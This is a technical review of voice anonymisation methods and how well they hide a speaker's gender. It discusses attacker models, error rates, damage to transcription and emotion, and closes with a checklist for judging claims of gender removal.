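Voice anonymisation is meant to hide who is speaking, usually by replacing the voice with that of a pseudo-speaker, often an artificial one. The choice of replacement determines whether the speaker's gender is still apparent. A pseudo-speaker of the same gender preserves it, one of the opposite gender reverses it, and choosing one at random or giving everyone the same voice hides it.

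One standard system in the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition for anonymisation methods, creates a replacement voice by averaging 100 speaker embeddings drawn from the 200 least like the original. If the pool contained both genders, most of those 200 would probably be of the opposite gender, and an attacker could reverse the result. *Inference Attacks for X-Vector Speaker Anonymization* (Bauer, Bao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system divides the pool by gender in practice, and its own experiments use same-gender pools.

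Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, ran a gender classifier on speech processed by four of the VoicePrivacy Challenge's baseline systems. The classifier was trained only on unprotected speech and was right 99% of the time on the original recordings. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes would be right 55% of the time. The descriptions of the systems come from Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*.

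| System | New voice | Pitch | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAdams | The speaker's own, with formants moved by a random amount | Not deliberately changed | 80% |
| Neural codec | Random pseudo-speaker | Generated anew | 67% |
| Quantised content | A speaker from the training data | F0 curve passed to the vocoder | 53% |
| Phonetic transcription | Artificial pseudo-speaker | Scaled at random for each speech sound | 47% |

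The two lowest figures are no better than guessing, although none of these systems was designed to hide gender. Qu and colleagues also found that a neural codec system hid sex well from a ready-made classifier, and suggest that the sex of its pseudo-speakers was random.

The result for the quantised-content system needs caution because the system's description mentions no change to the F0 curve. A vocoder usually reproduces the F0 it receives, as Noé and colleagues found with the same type of vocoder. If that happens here, the output combines a new timbre with the original speaker's pitch. A classifier not trained on such voices may fail to detect gender, while someone with a pitch tracker could still separate most men from most women.

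Champion, Jouvet and Larcher (2021), in *A Study of F0 Modification for X-Vector Based Speech Pseudonymization Across Gender*, addressed this by giving the F0 curve the pseudo-speaker's statistics:

$$\hat{x}_t = \mu_y + \frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_x}(x_t - \mu_x)$$

Here *x_t* is the logarithm of F0 at time *t*, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation for the original speaker (*x*) and the pseudo-speaker (*y*). Transforming F0 this way always made speakers harder to identify for an attacker with access to the same system. It also lowered the transcription WER from 7.24% to 6.74% when the pseudo-speaker was of the opposite gender, perhaps because pitch and timbre then matched.

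Bauer and colleagues measured the leak more directly. They gave each of 29 speakers a pseudo-speaker averaged from 100 random voices, which should reveal nothing about the original. Their attack still identified the right speaker 46% of the time from new recordings. When they made the pitch and content features the same for everyone, accuracy fell to 3.5%, which is chance. The experiment tested speaker identity, but pitch separates men from women far more reliably than it separates individuals, so an unchanged F0 curve should reveal gender at least as well.

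Results from classifiers retrained on anonymised speech are harder to interpret. In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) report recovering gender almost perfectly from speech anonymised by the quantised-content system. However, they chose the replacement voices by attributes such as gender, so their classifier may have recognised the replacement voice's gender rather than the original speaker's.

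A good anonymity score in the VoicePrivacy challenge is not evidence that a system hides gender. The 2024 challenge computed the EER separately for men and women and averaged the two, so systems were not penalised for leaving every speaker's gender obvious. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) adds cross-gender trials.

### Damage to words, emotion and naturalness

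The table gives the WER on LibriSpeech, in percent. The studies used different speech recognisers, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows. The last row is a challenge entry that transcribed the speech with Whisper and had a synthetic voice read out the text.

| Method | Original | Rebuilt, gender unchanged | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch shift only | 4.02 | – | 4.43 |
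| Zero-evidence pipeline | 4.02 | 4.79 | 4.81 |
| GenGAN | 4.36 | 6.78 | 23.36 |
| RASO | 1.84 | – | 2.47 |
| Transcription and synthesis | 1.85 | – | 3.75 |

In the zero-evidence pipeline, almost all the added errors come from taking the speech apart and rebuilding it, so a better vocoder might remove them. In GenGAN, most of the damage comes from the generator. One likely cause is its squared-difference loss, which favors a blurred average when the network can't predict the detail. Nearly one word in four is transcribed incorrectly, which makes GenGAN unsuitable for most transcription.

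These methods preserve words better than emotion. In the 2024 challenge, software recognised four emotions with an average recall of 71% in the original recordings. After transcription and synthesis, its recall was 31% (chance is 25%), and it recognised almost no sad speech as sad. The rule-compliant system that best preserved both words and emotion kept recall at 61% with a WER of 2.37%, but it hid identity less well. Transcription and synthesis with a single voice should hide gender completely, apart from what the words reveal. But a recipient who doesn't need the emotion may need only a transcript, which would be simpler.

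The papers on GenGAN, the zero-evidence pipeline and RASO don't measure emotion. The zero-evidence pipeline probably removes much of it, because it gives every recording the same average pitch and spread. A man's excited sentence at 180 Hz and his tired one at 110 Hz end up with the same average pitch. Calculating one ratio per speaker, from several recordings, would preserve that difference.

Few researchers have asked people how natural the altered speech sounds. Listeners in the study by Noé and colleagues found rebuilt speech less natural than the originals, but hiding the speaker's sex did not reduce naturalness further. In the study by Koutsogiannaki and colleagues, adding the woman's speaking style and shifting the pitch lowered the quality ratings of the two male voices by 0.3 and 0.6 points on a five-point scale, to 3.8 for both. Those voices were synthetic to begin with and read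 transport announcements. Real conversation, with noise, laughter and interruptions, would be a harder test.

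## Testing the removal with an attacker who knows about it

When Chouchane and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 to hide gender, a ready-made classifier failed on the protected embeddings, but a retrained one succeeded almost every time. A claim to have removed gender therefore means little without knowing which attackers were tested and how strong they were. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) measures a system's privacy as the lowest error rate that any attacker achieves. A successful attack proves that a method fails, but unsuccessful ones only suggest that it works, because nobody can try every attacker.

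### What the attacker knows, holds and wants

Rahman and colleagues describe an attacker by objective, opportunity and resources. For example, a company might send altered customer calls to an outside transcription service. The attacker could be an employee of the service who wants to know which customers are women (the objective), has 25 altered calls from each customer (the opportunity) and can run the altering software on other recordings (the resources). Changing any of the three can change the result of the test.

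Most studies use one of three attackers:

| Attacker | Knows | Does |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Nothing about the protection | Applies a classifier trained on ordinary speech |
| Semi-informed | The method, and can run it | Retrains the classifier on speech protected by the same method |
| Informed | The method and its exact settings | Retrains with those settings, or tries to undo the processing |

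The definition of the informed attacker used here comes from *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026), but the names for attackers are not standard, so what an attacker did is a better guide than its label. Tsaprazlis and colleagues, for example, call an attacker "informed" if it has the anonymisation software but uses a model that has never trained on the software's output.

The attacker's objective matters because a method can defeat one attack and fail against another. *From Sound to Occupancy* (Chae and Son, 2026) tested a microphone sensor that detects whether an office is occupied and sends only short embeddings to a server. The attacker knows the encoder and has labelled recordings of the people in the room. The attacker recovered at most 1% of the spoken words from the embeddings, but picked the right speaker out of 40 in 69% to 77% of the recordings.

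### Running the test

1. Write down what the attacker knows, holds and wants.
2. Run an ignorant attacker on the original recordings and on the protected versions. If the classifier makes many errors on the originals, replace it with a better one.
3. Protect a separate set of labelled recordings with the same software, letting it make new random choices, and retrain the classifier on them.
4. Test the retrained classifier on speakers who were in neither its training data nor the protection system's. Then repeat the test on another dataset.
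5. Measure the damage at the same settings: the WER, the EER for speaker verification if the recipient needs to tell speakers apart, and listeners' ratings of naturalness.

Retraining is easy to do badly, and a badly trained attacker makes the protection look stronger than it is. The 2025 attacker challenge invited teams to identify speakers in speech from seven anonymisation systems. The best attacks cut the EER by 25% to 44% compared with the standard semi-informed attacker. Four of the systems had seemed to have an EER of at least 40%, but none stayed above that level, according to Tomashenko and colleagues' account of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge. They conclude that high EERs can come from attackers that generalise poorly. On six of the seven systems, the most successful team adapted an existing speaker recognition model to the protected speech.

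The 2026 challenge took a similar approach. According to Miao and colleagues, its attacker trains first on about 9,000 hours of speech converted from one voice to another, then on the output of the system under test. The quantised-content system's EER for identity fell from 34% in the 2024 challenge to 21% in the new test. Part of the drop may come from the new cross-gender pairs, which the organisers added because an attacker doesn't know whether a system has kept the speaker's gender.

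These results concern speaker identity, but the lesson also applies to gender. A sensible minimum is to test against three attackers, which are a fine-tuned large pretrained model, a classifier trained from scratch, and a classifier trained on pitch alone. As a control, each should also be trained and tested on unprotected speech, where we expect almost no errors. If an attacker does poorly on unprotected speech, its errors on protected speech are not evidence that the protection works.

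Results on a second dataset depend on both the protection and the attacker. If a classifier trained on protected audiobooks fails to identify speaker gender in protected telephone calls, the protection may be working, or the classifier may not generalize to telephone audio. Retraining it on protected calls from other speakers would show which explanation is right.

The words can also reveal gender. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) uses transcription and synthesis to isolate what the words reveal about a speaker's identity. A classifier trained to predict gender from transcripts alone would show how much gender information any method that preserves the words must leave in the speech. *VoxAnon* (2026) found that privacy tests are biased when the data has uneven numbers of speakers with different attributes, and that some differences between groups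 remain even with balanced data.

WER alone isn't enough to measure how much the removal damages the speech. Tomashenko and colleagues note that WER doesn't always match how intelligible listeners find the speech. LibriSpeech, the usual test set, contains only clean recordings of English read aloud, so a low WER there may not mean a low WER on a noisy call.

### Rereading the RASO comparison

Qu and colleagues ran an ignorant and a semi-informed attack on RASO, the zero-evidence pipeline and a neural codec anonymiser. The table gives their results in percent and includes a column for an ignorant attacker who reverses every answer when the EER is above 50%.

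| Speech | EER, ignorant | EER, ignorant with reversal | EER, semi-informed | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | 7.22 | – | 1.84 |
| Zero-evidence pipeline | 36.88 | 36.88 | 16.37 | 2.48 |
| Neural codec | 48.56 | 48.56 | 32.15 | 5.90 |
| RASO | 55.38 | 44.62 | 47.25 | 2.47 |

Retraining the attacker more than halved the EER for the zero-evidence pipeline, to about 16%, so the attacker was right about 84% of the time. In Noé and colleagues' own test, a retrained classifier had an EER of 24%. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the lower EER is the one to plan for. The neural codec looked nearly perfect against the ignorant attacker, but the retrained attacker was right about 68% of the time.

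For RASO, the ignorant attacker does slightly better with its answers reversed than the attacker who retrained, even though the drop from 55.38% to 47.25% looks like a small loss of privacy. Retraining should not leave an attacker worse off, so either the difference is due to chance or the retraining missed something.

Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond EER*, use a score that counts consistently wrong answers as a leak. It starts from the AUC after allowing for swapped labels:

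$$P = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\ \text{AUC}^{*} - 0.5)}{0.5}$$

A score of 1 means the classifier performs at chance, and 0 means it separates the sexes perfectly. An AUC of 0.2 counts as 0.8 and gives a score of 0.4. But the attacker is a ready-made classifier, so a good score shows protection only against an attacker who doesn't know about the removal.

The classifier in the RASO comparison is also weak. Its EER on unprotected speech is 7.22%, while pitch alone misclassifies only about 2% to 4% of adults in small studies. Qu and colleagues don't report how the retrained classifier performs on unprotected speech, so readers can't tell whether it was stronger.

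Their description of the retraining is also ambiguous. They fine-tuned a classifier on speech from the three methods "respectively", which suggests a separate classifier for each, but they then say the test assesses RASO's resilience against classifiers adapted to "competing methods". If the classifier used to attack RASO was fine-tuned only on the other methods' speech, the 47.25% would not come from a semi-informed attack.

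The test set has 20 men and 20 women. If a classifier tends to make the same mistake on all of a speaker's recordings, the results are only about as informative as 40 separate answers. The standard error of an error rate near 47% is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{40}} \approx 0.08$$

which gives a range from about 32% to 63%. The advantage over the zero-evidence pipeline is too large for chance to explain easily, but the advantage over the neural codec might not hold up with other speakers. RASO may well be the best of the three, and its WER is as low as any. The evidence that it hides sex almost completely is thin.

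### Exposed speakers and repeated recordings

The EER can also be close to 50% when some speakers have no protection. Suppose a classifier recognises one woman in ten with certainty and gives the other women scores with the same distribution as the men's. Its EER is 47.4%, about the same as the retrained attacker's on RASO.

Identity tests show that anonymisation can protect some speakers much better than others. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) tested 18 combinations of anonymiser, attacker and amount of speech. Many speakers were almost perfectly linkable and many others not at all, but the speakers in each group changed with the combination. Only five were easy to link in all 18, so a person who looks safe from one attacker may be exposed to another. Averaging results over men and women can also hide differences between them.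 One entry in the 2024 challenge had an identity EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, while another had 24% for women and 37% for men.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues built VoxGuard to test for attacks that identify speakers with very few false matches. They anonymised two datasets with the quantised-content system, then fine-tuned a speaker recognition model on one (VCTK) and tested it on the other (ParaSpeechCaps). The attacker compares a new recording with several known recordings of the target, using either their average embedding or the closest match. The table gives, in percent, the EER for identity and the share of true matches the attacker finds while wrongly accepting one in 10,000 non-matches.

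| Known recordings | EER, average | EER, closest match | Matches found, average | Matches found, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 40.0 | 40.9 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 36.3 | 35.1 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 60 | 35.9 | 31.3 | 0.4 | 28.0 |
| 200 | 36.5 | 20.8 | 0.3 | 52.8 |

With 30 recordings, the two ways of comparing had nearly the same EER, but the closest match found about 100 times as many people with high confidence. Without fine-tuning, the EER stayed at 46% or above however much speech the attacker had. The high-confidence figures depend on few errors, because a false-match rate of one in 10,000 is only about five of the 50,000 non-matching pairs. Some closest matches may also be between recordings from the same session that share background sound.

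Tsaprazlis and colleagues first compared attribute embeddings for gender and accent by cosine similarity, and the results were close to random. Logistic regression on the same kind of embeddings then classified both attributes almost perfectly.

Such a contrast is easy to produce. Suppose an embedding has 100 numbers, of which one is +1 for women and −1 for men and the rest are random with a variance of 1. The similarity of two embeddings averages about 0.01 for speakers of the same gender and −0.01 for speakers of different genders. Its spread is about 0.1, so a single similarity score is a poor guide to whether two speakers share a gender, but logistic regression can learn to use only the number that encodes gender.

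The gender result is still weaker evidence than the identity results. The paper gives no accuracy for either attribute, although the tests used 20,000 pairs for each attribute and scenario, and between 1 and 200 known recordings. It also describes the classifier in two ways, first as deciding whether two recordings share an attribute and later as deciding whether an attribute is present. The classifier may also have recognised the gender of the replacement voice. VoxGuard therefore shows that a failed similarity test proves little, but it doesn't establish how much information about the original speaker's gender remains.

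More recordings should also help an attacker infer a speaker's gender. If a classifier is right on 60% of recordings and its errors are independent, a majority vote over the 25 calls in the earlier example is right 85% of the time. A classifier often makes the same mistake about the same voice, so the real gain would be smaller. Even so, a test on single recordings understates the risk to regular callers.

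### Combining gender with other attributes

Gender alone rarely identifies a speaker, but it helps an attacker narrow down the candidates. Suppose 20 people match an anonymous speaker's age, accent and profession, and half of them are women. If the attacker is 80% sure that the speaker is a woman, each woman's probability of being the speaker rises from 5% to 8%, and each man's falls to 2%. If the attacker could guess three independent attributes this reliably, and each split the candidates in half, the probability for someone who matched all three guesses would rise by a factor of 1.6³, or about four.

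Rahman and colleagues studied such profiles for 72 celebrities in VoxCeleb2, using gender, three age groups, 29 accents (estimated from nationality) and six professions. With the true attributes, 39% of the speakers had a unique profile. The published group sizes imply 38 or 39 different profiles, so an attacker who knew all the true attributes and guessed among the matching speakers would pick the right one a little over half the time.

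The researchers then used classifiers to infer the attributes from one unprotected recording per speaker. The classifiers were right about gender 99% of the time, age 76%, accent 64% and profession 53%. Matching these guesses against the true profiles identified 28% of the speakers, compared with 1.4% by chance. Matching them against profiles that the same classifiers had inferred from other recordings identified 33%. The classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes, and a consistent mistake, such as always classifying a woman as a man, links two recordings as well as a correct guess does.

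On anonymised recordings, the attacker's reported success rate was 18% to 29% against inferred profiles and 24% to 42% against true ones. The higher figures are inconsistent with the accuracy reported for individual attributes. To match a true profile, the attacker must get all four attributes right, so the success rate can't exceed the accuracy for the hardest attribute. With the phonetic transcription system, the attacker got profession right only 26% of the time, yet the reported success rate was 38%. Perhaps the calculation leaves out speakers whose inferred profile matched nobody, which would inflate the other figures as well.

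These classifiers were trained only on unprotected speech, and the attacker accepted only exact matches. An attacker who retrained them and allowed partial matches would probably do better. On the other hand, 72 people are easier to tell apart than the customers of a large bank. The study also doesn't report how many speakers would be unique without gender, so we can't tell from it how much hiding gender alone would help. The benefit would vary widely between people. For example, among ten accountants of the same age and accent, hiding gender would help the only woman most.

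Information that comes with a recording can matter more than anything in the voice. *The Impact of Side Information on Voice Privacy* (Thiombiano, Larson and colleagues, 2026) assigned invented addresses and households to 22,024 Common Voice speakers, following census figures for one English district. A semi-informed attacker then tried to find a description that fitted exactly one person. With only one anonymised recording, the attacker succeeded 38% of the time, about what chance would give. Knowing the neighbourhood and household size raised this to 72%, although chance alone would still have given about 38%. These details narrow the search to a small group, where a voice match too vague to identify one person among thousands can be enough.

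### A checklist for claims that a method removes gender

1. Does the claim state what the attacker knew, held and wanted?
2. Did the testers retrain several classifiers on the output of this exact method, and do they report the most successful one, with any EER above 50% reversed?
3. Do the same classifiers make almost no errors on unprotected speech, and fewer than pitch alone?
4. Are the test speakers new to both the classifier and the protection system, and does the margin of error reflect the number of speakers and not the number of recordings?
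5. Does the result hold on a second dataset after retraining there?
6. Are there separate results for men and women, for individual speakers and for several recordings of one person?
7. Who assigned the gender labels, and did the test include people whose voice and label disagree?
8. Do the WER, the verification EER and the listeners' ratings come from the same settings as the privacy result?
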